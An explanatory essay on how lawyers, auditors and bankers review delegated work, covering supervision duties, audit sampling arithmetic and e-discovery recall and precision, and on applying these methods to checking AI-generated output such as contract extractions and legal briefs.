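# How Lawyers, Auditors and Bankers Check Delegated Work, and What Carries Over to Reviewing AI Output

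## Who answers for delegated work, and how a check is measured

In law, auditing and banking, the person who answers for a piece of work often did not do it. A junior lawyer drafts the brief that a partner files with a court. Trainee accountants test the invoices behind an audit opinion. A bank clerk enters a payment that someone else releases. Each profession has procedures for checking such work before anyone relies on it, and its members now apply them to AI output. The share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in the year to 2025, according to a survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI.

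Delegated work involves three roles. The preparer, a person or an AI system, produces the work. The reviewer checks it before anyone uses it. The signer takes formal responsibility for it, whether or not they reviewed it. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a partner who reads an associate's brief and then signs it is both reviewer and signer.

### Three chains of delegation

A court filing usually starts with a paralegal or an associate (a salaried lawyer below the rank of partner). A partner reviews the draft, and a lawyer signs and files it, which certifies certain things to the court. Each state's rules of professional conduct impose the duty to supervise, and they largely follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' association. The ABA's *Rule 5.1* (2019) requires partners to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that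 give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. It also requires a lawyer who directly supervises another to make reasonable efforts to see that the other lawyer follows them. The ABA's *Rule 5.3* (2022) creates matching duties for supervising paralegals and other nonlawyers.

Supervisors are responsible for a subordinate's violation only if they ordered the conduct, knowingly ratified it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and took no reasonable action. So a partner who never read a bad brief is not necessarily responsible for the associate's violation, but may have committed a separate one by failing to supervise. The comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of a Partner or Supervisory Lawyer*, that state's version of the rule, make this explicit and do not reduce the associate's own duties.

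The rules don't set how much of the work a partner must read. According to the Minnesota comments, informal supervision and periodic review are ordinarily enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers. The State Bar of Arizona is stricter about newcomers. It tells supervisors to review all written work by the lawyers under them "at least for a while", but adds that a managing lawyer does not guarantee a subordinate's compliance.

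The audit chain is longer. Staff auditors test a company's records and write up what they did. A senior auditor reviews their papers, a manager reviews the senior's work, and the engagement partner, who has primary responsibility for the audit, decides whether the evidence supports the opinion. Before the firm issues its report, a partner from outside the team carries out an engagement quality review. The US standard on supervision is *AS 1201*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies.

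AS 1201 is much more specific than the lawyers' rules. It requires reviewers to evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner may enlist seniors and managers to help supervise, but remains fully responsible. The partner must personally review enough of the file to judge the significant findings and the conclusions in the report, and must finish the review before the report goes out. The amount of supervision depends on the company's size and complexity, the task, the risk of material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts), and the "knowledge, skill, and ability" of each team member.

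Review can fail even when every level of responsibility is filled. Staff of the PCAOB describe an illustrative case in which an audit team didn't sufficiently test a client's controls over a business combination. The firm traced this partly to insufficient review by the partner, who appeared to have relied heavily on a senior manager new to the team. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to clarify the partner's duty of care in supervision and review, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator.

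In a bank the chain can be as short as two people. A clerk enters a payment and an approver releases it, or a loan officer assembles a credit file and someone with a high enough approval limit agrees to lend. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, wants banks to separate three functions: making commitments for the bank, paying out its funds, and accounting for its assets and liabilities. The controls it lists include loan approval limits, cross-checking and double signatures. Under what bankers call the four-eyes rule, or maker-checker, a second person must approve an action before it takes effect. *Four eyes*, a reference page for treasurers on the ACT Wiki, describes the aim as preventing any employee from both committing and concealing fraud or errors.

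The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness* (2023) call for American banks to have clear lines of authority, loan files that allow an informed lending decision, and independent, ongoing credit review. If a bank falls short, its regulator can demand a plan to fix the problem. According to the Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2021), directors should delegate the daily business but cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences of unsound policies and practices, and a responsible board will not "merely rubber-stamp" what management recommends. Rubber-stamping means approving work without an examination that could have changed the decision. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) makes senior management responsible for a control framework that ensures people effectively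 carry out the responsibilities delegated to them.

In all three professions, the person who delegates work remains responsible for it. Supervision in a law firm or an audit team mostly guards against colleagues who are inexperienced, careless or mistaken, while separation of duties in a bank also guards against colleagues who are stealing. None of these rules and standards sets the share of a preparer's errors that a reviewer has to find.

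### When the preparer is an AI system

The ABA applied lawyers' duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). As Williams summarises it, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations and must verify its output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results, and may draw on other people's expertise to meet these duties. Some courts have since added review rules for AI-assisted filings.

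This is close to the auditors' approach, in which supervision varies with the risk of the task and the ability of the person doing it. Both that approach and Arizona's "for a while" assume that the supervisor can find out how able the preparer is. That is realistic with an associate, because the firm interviewed them and a partner who has marked up their drafts for six months has a fair idea of what the next one will be like.

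The assumption is weaker for an AI tool. The vendor may replace the underlying model, in which case the partner's experience was with a different preparer. A tool that summarises depositions well may also be poor at finding the authority that controls a case. Williams argues that lawyers therefore need evidence about how a particular tool performs on a particular task, and that such evidence barely exists for legal work. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. The principle in Opinion 512 seems right, but most lawyers lack the information they need to apply it.

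Human preparers also have professional duties. The associate can face discipline for a false brief, and AS 1201 requires every member of an audit team to bring significant disagreements or concerns to the attention of the appropriate people. An AI system has no licence to lose and no professional duty to flag passages it is uncertain about. It may flag some anyway, but a reviewer cannot take the absence of a flag as a sign of confidence.

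### Kinds of error

An error of commission is something false in the work, such as a citation to a case that does not exist. An error of omission is something missing that should be there, such as a sale that a company shipped but never recorded. In law, the typical omission is a missed authority. Williams reports that one New York judge called disregard for controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

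Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page points to them. Auditors have long accepted that they cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, a limit set out in the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*. They start instead from a different source where the missing item would appear, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales or later cash payments for unrecorded purchases. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot find omissions even in principle, and that redoing the work is the only way to find them. The second claim is too strong wherever such an independent source exists.

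Errors also differ in how a reviewer can confirm them. A reviewer can confirm a mechanical error by comparison or recalculation, such as a column in a loan schedule that does not add up or a quotation that does not match the court judgment it came from. A conceptual error is an error of judgment, such as a brief that argues under the wrong legal test. PCAOB sampling rules include a similar distinction, requiring auditors to consider whether a misstatement is a difference in principle or in application, and whether it came from misunderstood instructions or carelessness.

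Mechanical and conceptual errors can each be errors of commission or omission. A fabricated citation is an error of commission, and it is mechanical because one search in a legal database will reveal it. A missing signature page in a loan file is a mechanical omission, which a reviewer with a checklist will catch. A defence that nobody thought to plead is a conceptual omission, and finding it takes a reviewer who knows the law and has thought about the facts. A reviewer may catch nearly all the errors of one type and few of another, so a single figure for "errors caught" can mislead.

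### Measuring a check

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds. If a loan file contains eight errors and the approver finds six, the rate is 75%. Residual error is what remains after review, here two errors:

residual error = errors made × (1 − detection rate)

Recall and precision come from the study of searching. Recall is the share of the items sought that a search finds. If a legal team finds 800 of the 1,000 relevant emails, its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. If a bank's screening flags 50 payments and 10 are faulty, its precision is 20%. A detection rate is recall when the items sought are errors. Precision matters too, because a reviewer who queries every line has perfect recall but is no help.

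Williams doubts that such statistics carry over to AI drafting. Recall and precision suit a closed set of documents, whereas a generated brief is a single piece of writing, and a judgement about it does not generalise to the next. This is less true of the citations in a brief than of the brief as a whole. A firm that checks every citation in a hundred briefs can compute an error rate, although the rate will not include authorities the briefs should have cited but did not.

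Checking every document does not bring the detection rate to 100% because, as the PCAOB points out, an auditor can examine a document and still fail to recognise the misstatement in it.

Suppose a human preparer works through 200 items, such as the entries in a schedule of loans, and gets 20 wrong. The reviewer catches half of the errors, so 10 remain. The bank then gives the job to an AI system, which gets only 12 wrong. But the reviewer has come to trust the system, reads quickly, and catches only 10% of the errors. That leaves 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 errors, averaged over many such schedules. The AI system makes 40% fewer errors than the human preparer, but the finished schedule has slightly more. These figures are invented, and the last column of the table adds the case in which the reviewer stays as careful as before.

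| | Human preparer, careful reviewer | AI preparer, trusting reviewer | AI preparer, careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Errors found | 10 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Errors left | 10 | 10.8 | 6 |

The bank breaks even on the switch at a detection rate of one in six, about 17%, since 12 × 5/6 = 10. It gains only if the rate is higher, however much the raw output has improved.

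A manager would normally see only the row of errors found, because missed errors leave no record. That row falls from 10 to 1.2, mostly because of the reviewer's inattention, but a manager could easily read the fall as proof that the AI system hardly makes mistakes. A low count of corrections can result from excellent work or from a reviewer who has stopped looking, so the bank has to measure the quality of the output and the quality of the review separately. To measure the output, someone compares a set of items with answers known to be right. To measure the review, someone needs to know how many errors there were to find, for instance by planting a few on purpose.

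Research on legal AI has mostly measured the tools' output. Williams cites findings that earlier versions of commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Even current error rates would not show how many false statements will reach a court, because that depends on how many the lawyers catch. The residual-error formula also counts a wrong page number and an invented precedent equally. Williams treats severity as a separate measure, alongside how often a tool fails and how likely someone is to catch the failure, and finds that existing studies of legal AI do not grade it.

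## Deciding how much to check: audit sampling

Many early audits covered every transaction in the period. At the start of the twentieth century, companies became too large for this and auditors began to test selected items instead, according to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. For decades, auditors had no agreed way to decide how many items to test. A 1955 study compared the tests that several accountants would run on the same case and found no clear pattern. Statistical methods offered a way to set the number, and in 1962 an AICPA committee concluded that auditing standards allowed them.

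Audit sampling means examining some of the items in a group to reach a conclusion about the whole group. An auditor who checks three odd-looking entries only to see whether those three are wrong is not sampling, because those entries can't support a conclusion about the rest. The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lists examining every item and selecting specific items as alternatives to sampling. Auditors often combine sampling with these methods. In one AICPA example, a company has bought $2 million of fixed assets, $1.6 million of it in five large purchases and the rest in 400 small ones. The auditor might examine all five large purchases and then decide whether the risk of error in the remaining $400,000 justifies a sample.

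### From population to decision

Suppose a company made 10,000 payments in a year, and its rules require a manager to approve each one. To check whether managers did so, an auditor would use attribute sampling, which estimates how many items have some feature, such as a missing approval.

The auditor starts by defining the population, here all 10,000 payments, and checking that the list is complete, because a sample drawn from the list cannot reveal payments missing from it. The auditor must also decide what counts as an error before examining any payments, including whether an approval dated the day after the payment is good enough. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, a payment that the auditor cannot examine because its paperwork is missing should ordinarily count as a deviation, the standard's term for a failure to follow a control.

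The auditor then sets a tolerable rate, the highest error rate they could accept without changing the audit plan. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when the auditor will rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more when other tests support the same conclusion. The auditor also sets a confidence level to limit sampling risk, the chance that the sample misrepresents the whole. At 95% confidence, a population with an error rate at or above the tolerable limit will pass no more than one time in 20.

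These two numbers determine the size of the sample. The auditor selects that many payments at random, examines them, and projects the errors to the population. If 3 payments in a sample of 100 were unapproved, the auditor estimates that about 300 of the 10,000 were. Auditors project dollar amounts the same way. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items from a population of 1,000, and projects a total of $60,000.

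A projection is only a best estimate, so the auditor needs a margin between it and the tolerable misstatement before accepting the result. If the auditor can tolerate $50,000 of misstatement in an account, a projection of $10,000 is reassuring but one close to $50,000 is not. When a control fails the test, the auditor can examine more items, look for another control that does the same job, or plan the rest of the audit as if the control did not work.

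### How many items to examine

The smallest useful sample is one in which the auditor expects to find no errors at all. Suppose exactly 5% of the payments lack approval. The chance that a payment drawn at random is fine is 0.95, and the chance that n payments are all fine is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The auditor needs n to be large enough that such a lucky draw is rare:

(1 − tolerable rate)^n = 1 − confidence

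Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, this comes to 58.4, so the auditor examines 59 payments. At a tolerable rate of 1%, the auditor examines 299.

The formula does not include the number of payments in the population. The PCAOB confirms that population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. This is counterintuitive. In a mock-trial experiment, *Audit Sampling Methods And Juror Negligence Awards*, the auditors had examined 1% of a population, and jurors who found them negligent would have wanted more than 17% examined before changing their verdict. For 10,000 payments, that would be more than 1,700 items.

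One error is enough to fail a 59-item sample. *Isolating and correcting errors while auditing accounts* (Hendriks, Kraaikamp and colleagues, 2004) gives the multipliers that auditors use when they find errors. To get the highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence, the auditor divides 3 by the sample size after finding no errors, 4.75 after one error, and 6.3 after two. Two errors in 60 items are 3.3% of the sample, but the true rate could be as high as 10.5%, which is why the PCAOB treats two deviations in 60 as too many for a 5% limit.

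A minimal sample therefore leads auditors to reject a lot of acceptable work. If the true error rate is 1%, below the 5% limit, a sample of 59 items will include at least one error about 45% of the time. An auditor who expects the occasional error can examine 95 items instead and allow one. Work with a 1% error rate then passes about 75% of the time, up from 55%.

### Giving each dollar an equal chance

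Attribute sampling treats a missing approval on a $50 payment the same as one on a $50,000 payment. Monetary unit sampling is usually better when the auditor cares about the total amount of error. It gives each dollar in the account an equal chance of selection, so larger items are more likely to be picked.

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey, traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with Frederick Stephan of Princeton and presented results in 1963. They needed a method for accounts in which nearly every item is correct. When a sample contains no errors, the usual formulas give zero for both the estimated error and its uncertainty, even though items outside the sample may be wrong.

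The auditor keeps a running total of the recorded amounts, selects dollars at a fixed interval along it, and examines the item that contains each selected dollar. In an example from Hendriks and colleagues, the account totals €1 million and the auditor selects 100 euros, one in every €10,000. An invoice for €5,000 has a 50% chance of being selected, one for €100 has a 1% chance, and anything of €10,000 or more is certain to be selected. The auditor can tolerate €40,000 of error. If the sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error in the account is three intervals, or €30,000, and the account passes. If one selected item is entirely wrong, the bound rises to €47,500 and the account fails.

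Many items are only partly wrong. If a company records a €1,500 invoice at €2,000, a quarter of the recorded amount is wrong, so the auditor projects an error equal to a quarter of the sampling interval, or €2,500 for an interval of €10,000.

The method is weaker at finding amounts recorded too low, because an item's chance of selection depends on its recorded value. It will almost never select a €9,000 invoice that someone recorded as €90, and it will never select an item recorded at zero.

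### Errors the reviewer looks at and misses

All of this arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. The chance of failing to do so is nonsampling risk. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make it negligible, and the risk model in its standard assumes that they have. (Amendments to the paragraph on nonsampling risk take effect on December 15, 2026.)

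If the assumption is wrong, the sample has to grow. Suppose 5% of the items are faulty but the reviewer notices only half of the faults. The chance that an item is faulty and the reviewer notices is 2.5%, so the formula becomes:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − detection rate × tolerable rate)

The number of items needed rises from 59 to 119. If the reviewer examines only 59 and reports no errors, confidence is about 78% instead of 95%. The table shows how many items the reviewer needs to examine for 95% confidence if they find no errors.

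| Tolerable rate | Reviewer notices every error | Reviewer notices half | Reviewer notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

A larger sample only helps if the reviewer's misses are random. A reviewer who does not know that a certain type of clause is unenforceable will overlook it in every contract sampled, so someone else has to check the reviewer's work to catch the problem.

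### What audit firms do

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national sampling experts at the Big 4 and two other international firms. When testing controls, audit teams typically plan on finding no deviations and set a tolerable deviation rate between 5% and 10%. Their samples are small, from 22 items (90% confidence and a 10% tolerable rate) to the 59 derived above.

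For tests of amounts, where auditors mostly use monetary unit sampling, the confidence levels range from 30% to 96%. At 30% confidence and with a 5% limit, the attribute formula would require only seven items. Such a small sample can be acceptable because an audit sample is rarely the only evidence. The firm that reported the 30% level uses it when the risk of error is low, the client's controls work and comparisons of the figures have turned up nothing odd.

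The PCAOB's risk model shows how this evidence combines. Suppose an auditor wants at most a 5% chance of missing a material misstatement. The auditor assumes the account is prone to error, and judges that the client's controls would miss such a misstatement half the time and the auditor's other procedures would miss it 30% of the time. The sample can then have a 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, chance of missing it. A reviewer of AI output who has no other controls or tests to catch what the sample misses cannot justify a sample as small as the auditor's.

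Audit firms are often less rigorous about selecting items than about the arithmetic of sampling. Five of the six firms allow haphazard selection in control tests, where the auditor picks items without a system or random numbers. Only one of those five requires a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that people struggle to pick items without bias, and drawing a random sample in a spreadsheet takes only moments.

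*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports older data in which the median error rate was 2.4% of items across 55 sets of customer debts and 15.4% across 26 inventory audits. Those rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose data sets with many errors. In *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, Durney, Elder and Glover (2014) examined 160 sampling applications at one large firm after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. Compared with earlier research, errors were significantly rarer and smaller, samples were larger, and auditors were better at evaluating the errors they found.

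That favors sampling, but the data come from auditors' own work. As *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* points out, most studies of this kind collect the errors that auditors detected and recorded, so a low rate could partly reflect errors they missed.

### Explaining errors away

Auditors are supposed to project the errors they find in a sample. *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors* (Elder and Allen, 1998) examined working papers from three large firms and found that auditors often failed to do so. The reason they recorded most often was that the error was immaterial. That is a mistake when the error comes from a sample. In the earlier $3,000 example, the error looks trivial until the auditor multiplies it by 20. The auditors also did not explicitly consider sampling risk.

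Auditors may also decide not to project an error because it seems to be a one-off. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, defined an "anomalous error" as one that arises from an isolated event and so does not represent the errors in the population. Such errors exist, but nearly every error looks isolated after someone has investigated it. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997), 141 auditors from five of the then Big 6 firms considered six scenarios. They were more likely to project the errors if they had experience of the task or worked at a firm with more structured methods.

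Researchers have disagreed about how much harm this does. Hendriks and colleagues describe a 1986 argument by Burgstahler and Jiambalvo that uses an urn in which red objects represent errors. Suppose an auditor draws 100 of the urn's 1,000 objects and gets two red balls and one red cube. Extrapolating from all three gives an estimate of 30 red objects in the urn. Treating the cube as unique gives about 21, which is too low if the urn also holds red cones and discs that the auditor has not seen. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo argued that auditors can rarely rule that out in real accounts.

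Wheeler, Dusenbury and Reimers (1997) replied that leaving out unique errors can make an estimate more accurate. If such errors really are rare, the estimate is slightly too low on average but varies less from sample to sample. This is a fair point about estimation, but an auditor also has to decide whether to approve the accounts, and for that decision an estimate that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

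Hendriks and colleagues calculated how dangerous it is to treat errors as isolated, after employees of the Netherlands Court of Audit brought them the problem. In their extreme case, the auditor treats every error as unique, examines the €1,000 segment around it in full, and does not project it to the rest of the account. Suppose 11% of a €1 million account is wrong and the sample of 100 contains 11 errors. An auditor using normal projection would estimate about €110,000 of error. The auditor who isolates each error instead adds up 11 small known amounts, treats the other 89 sampled euros as a clean sample, and arrives at an upper bound of about €34,500. This is below the €40,000 limit, so the account passes. With this procedure, an account with 11% of its value in error is almost certain to pass, and the chance of approval falls below 5% only when the error exceeds 24%.

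No honest auditor would go that far, but the same analysis shows when isolating errors is safe. If the auditor divides the account into two parts before drawing the sample, and does not use a much larger sample than necessary, the chance of wrongly approving the account stays within 5%. The problem comes mainly from dividing the account after seeing the errors.

Firms still differ on whether auditors may treat errors as anomalies. One of the six in the survey by Christensen and colleagues bans it, while another lets the audit team do it without consulting anyone. Auditors also have a commercial temptation to do it, since projecting errors creates more work. A research review by Elder et al. notes that auditors may also understate risks during planning to reduce testing.

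### Sampling AI output

Suppose a law firm has an AI system extract the termination date from 10,000 contracts. Sampling works well here because the list is complete, each date is either right or wrong, and a reviewer can tell which by opening the contract. If the reviewer checks a random sample of 299 dates without missing any errors and finds none, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 dates are wrong. The firm does not need to know how capable the system is. The result holds even if the vendor changed the model halfway through the batch, because the firm sampled from the combined output of both versions. Litigators use similar reasoning when they sample the documents that a search has discarded.

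But sampling is a poor way to catch errors. A sample of 299 contracts will on average include only 3% of the wrong dates in the batch. Auditors can accept this because their opinion concerns the accounts as a whole, but a client who misses one termination date may be stuck with a lease for another year. Even if the sample is clean, dozens of wrong dates could remain in the files. For work like this, a sample can show that the batch needs a full check, but a clean sample doesn't make the full check unnecessary.

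If the firm wants to favour large contracts, as monetary unit sampling does, it should take the contract values from its own records. Otherwise, a contract that the AI system misread as small would have too little chance of being selected.

Williams objects to using statistics on drafting because a generated document is "not a sample from a space of writings". That is right for a single brief on a novel question, which the reviewer has to read. The objection is less convincing for a firm that generates 2,000 similar debt-collection letters a month, since the letters form a population whether a person or a machine wrote them. Williams also calls for task-by-task failure rates, which no one could calculate without pooling outputs from the same task.

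Williams makes a stronger case about informal trials, in which a lawyer tests a tool on a few documents and then relies on it. If the tool gets all of ten test documents right, the lawyer can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 26%.

Relying on a sample for future work also assumes that the system and its inputs will stay the same. Williams notes that performance is often unstable even within a named version. An update in effect brings in a new preparer, so the firm has to restart its count. After 299 clean outputs from the old version and 50 from the new one, only the 50 are direct evidence about the new version, and they support an error rate below about 6%, not 1%. If only 400 outputs arrive between updates, the firm would have to check about 210 of them to support a 1% limit for that batch, so sampling saves much less work.

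A new prompt, like a new model, creates a new population of outputs that needs its own sample. A reviewer who finds that the system misread a date in a scanned contract, blames the scan, adjusts the prompt and runs the batch again therefore needs to sample again. If the firm keeps the old outputs and corrects only that date, it is treating the error as isolated, which is what got auditors into trouble. It could instead draw a separate sample of scanned contracts to find out whether scanning is the cause.

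Running the same model again can also change the answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. At least one model had already got each question wrong, so these rates do not carry over to contracts. But they show why a firm should sample the outputs it will use and then keep them, since a clean sample from Monday's run does not cover a fresh run on Tuesday.

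Many documents can also contain an error even when average accuracy per field is high. If a contract summary has 20 fields and each is right 97% of the time, only about 54% of summaries will be entirely correct, assuming the errors are independent. A firm that relies on whole summaries should count a summary with any wrong field as an error.

Two systems with similar average success rates can need different checks. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) ran AI models three times on each web-programming task. Qwen3.8 Max succeeded in 57.6% of runs and Kimi K3 in 56.7%, but Qwen passed all three runs on 38.6% of the tasks and Kimi on 20.0%. Some of the variation may come from the grading, which was also repeated each time. When failures recur on the same kinds of task, a reviewer can learn which kinds to check in full and sample the rest. If failures occur on different kinds of task from run to run, past failures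 are a poor guide to what to check, and the reviewer has to sample the whole batch at random or check everything.

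## Checking a large set of documents in litigation

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute, a process called discovery. The side that receives a request has to find every document the request covers, often among hundreds of thousands of emails and files. It also has to withhold privileged documents, chiefly confidential exchanges between a client and its lawyers, which the other side has no right to see. Reviewers therefore decide whether each document is relevant to the request and whether it is privileged.

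Legal document reviews can be very large. When Verizon acquired MCI, the US Justice Department requested documents for its antitrust review. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) reports that 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week. Verizon handed over 176,440 items, and the review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document.

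### From first reading to production

Contract lawyers, hired for a single project, usually do the first-level review. They follow written instructions on what counts as relevant and flag anything that might be privileged. *Beyond the Bar*, by Emory, Gray and colleagues, reports that teams on large matters have dozens to hundreds of people. Many of these lawyers work for outside providers that charge less than law firms and send the results to the trial team.

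More senior lawyers then do second-level quality control, in which they recheck some of the decisions, correct mistakes and clarify the instructions. This works best when they know which decisions are doubtful. In a 2008 research exercise that Roitblat and colleagues describe, teams testing search methods appealed 966 of 13,339 relevance decisions by volunteer reviewers. The senior lawyer in charge reversed about 80% of those appealed.

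The privilege check is often a separate job, as it was in the Verizon review. A mistake here is harder to undo. A party that misses a relevant document can produce it later, but if it produces a privileged one, its opponent may already have read it, and the party can also lose the privilege. In *Mt. Hawley v. Felman* (2010), a federal court found that the plaintiff had produced over 30% too many documents and counted this as a factor in deciding that it had waived privilege.

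At the end, a lawyer certifies the production after making the "reasonable inquiry" that the federal rules require. The rules do not require perfection, so a lot depends on how well an ordinary review performs.

### How much lawyers thought they had found

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword searching on about 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches and sent the results to the lawyer, who could ask for more searches as often as they liked. The lawyers had insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, and work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied.

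Blair and Maron then sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. Average recall across the 40 requests they measured was 20%. This is an upper estimate, because they sampled only the parts of the database where they expected to find relevant documents.

Average precision was 79%, which helps explain the lawyers' confidence. Most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and they never saw the relevant ones that the searches missed. The searches failed largely because people use different words for the same thing. The case concerned a train that failed to stop, and Roitblat and colleagues note that one side called this "the unfortunate incident" in its documents, while the other side wrote of an "accident" or a "disaster".

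### When reviewers disagree

Reading every document avoids guessing keywords, but reviewers often disagree about what they have read. About two years after the Verizon review, Roitblat and colleagues gave 5,000 randomly chosen documents from it to two new teams of five experienced reviewers. Team A agreed with the original decision on 76% of the documents, Team B agreed with it on 72%, and the two teams agreed with each other on 70%.

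These figures overstate how well the reviewers agreed. The original lawyers had marked only about 10% of the sample as relevant, so someone who rejected every document unread would have agreed with them about 90% of the time. A better measure is overlap, which is the number of documents that both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, calculated from the same data that each team's overlap with the original review was about 16%, and their overlap with each other was 28%. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) also found low agreement among seven groups of reviewers on a different dataset, with no group clearly better than the rest.

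Turning disagreement into an accuracy score requires an answer key, and the choice of key can change the score greatly. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, made the decision where Teams A and B disagreed. The table scores the same decisions by Team A against two keys.

| Answer key | Team A's recall | Team A's precision |
|---|---|---|
| The original review | 49% | 20% |
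| Both teams' shared decisions, plus Oot's rulings | 77% | 61% |

The second answer key favours the new teams because it counts whatever they agreed on as correct. Measured against that key, the original review found only 216 of the 955 relevant documents (23%), although the Justice Department had accepted the production.

Disagreement also limits how high any accuracy score can be. A tool that was right about every document would still lose marks wherever the person who made the answer key was mistaken or took a different view. Ellen Voorhees found overlaps of 42% to 49% among professional assessors, and estimated a practical limit of about 65% recall with 65% precision. Reviewers can beat that limit if they learn how the person who made the key thinks, but nobody is perfectly consistent. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026)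 cites a state archivist whose judgements at two different times overlapped by 60% to 81%, depending on the category. If the archivist marked the same number of documents each time, the second attempt would have only 75% to 89% recall against the first.

### Manual against technology-assisted review

In technology-assisted review, people judge a small part of the collection and software uses their decisions to find the rest. The best-known comparison with manual review is a 2011 article by Grossman and Cormack. It used 836,165 Enron emails and attachments, and data from TREC, a research programme of the US standards institute NIST. Two teams, from the company H5 and the University of Waterloo, used technology-assisted review to answer five mock requests between them. Law students or professional reviewers manually judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack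 estimated their performance on the whole collection. A senior lawyer ruled on decisions that the competing teams appealed.

| Average over five requests | Technology-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of collection that people read | 1.9% | 100% (estimated from samples) |

The gap in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the gap in average recall was not statistically significant. The manual results varied greatly. Recall ranged from 25% to 80%, and on one request only 5% of the documents the law students selected were relevant.

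There are good reasons not to generalise from this result. Eleven teams took part in TREC that year, and Grossman and Cormack chose the two they thought most likely to beat manual review. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. The manual reviewers' decisions were first-pass judgements, without the second-level quality control that a law firm would add. The answer key depended on appeals from the competing teams, so any mistake that nobody appealed remained. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge this last problem but argue that it mostly helped the manual reviewers. The study shows that two good methods outperformed a first reading by people. Grossman and Cormack have since described the result similarly, as a finding about one rule-based method and one machine-learning method.

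They also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% of these misses as plain errors. For example, a reviewer looking for documents about the destruction of records had rejected an email whose author planned to spend the morning shredding. They attributed another 31% to misreading of the guidelines and considered only 4% open to argument.

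That would help supervisors, since a second look can correct plain errors. But Grossman and Cormack did the classifying themselves, on documents that the key already counted as relevant. The e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) says that other researchers, including William Webber, have concluded that judgements of relevance are inherently fuzzy. CloudNine, an e-discovery company, reports that two high-school students with no legal training did better than trained reviewers in a small test by Webber. If relevance is unclear, a second reviewer may only replace one opinion with another.

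### Testing the discarded documents

In a real review, a law firm doesn't have the correct answer for every document, but it can have a lawyer check a random sample of the discarded documents for relevant ones. This is called an elusion test, and the share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents. The reviewers mark 10,000 as relevant, and 8,000 of those really are. A lawyer reads 1,500 of the other 90,000 and finds 15 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 1%.

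missed documents = 90,000 × 15 / 1,500 = 900

recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 900) = about 90%

Fifteen is a small count, so the estimate is imprecise. At 95% confidence, the true elusion rate could be from about 0.56% to 1.64%, which is about 500 to 1,480 missed documents and a recall of roughly 84% to 94%. The recall range would be a little wider if the firm had also estimated the 8,000 from a sample.

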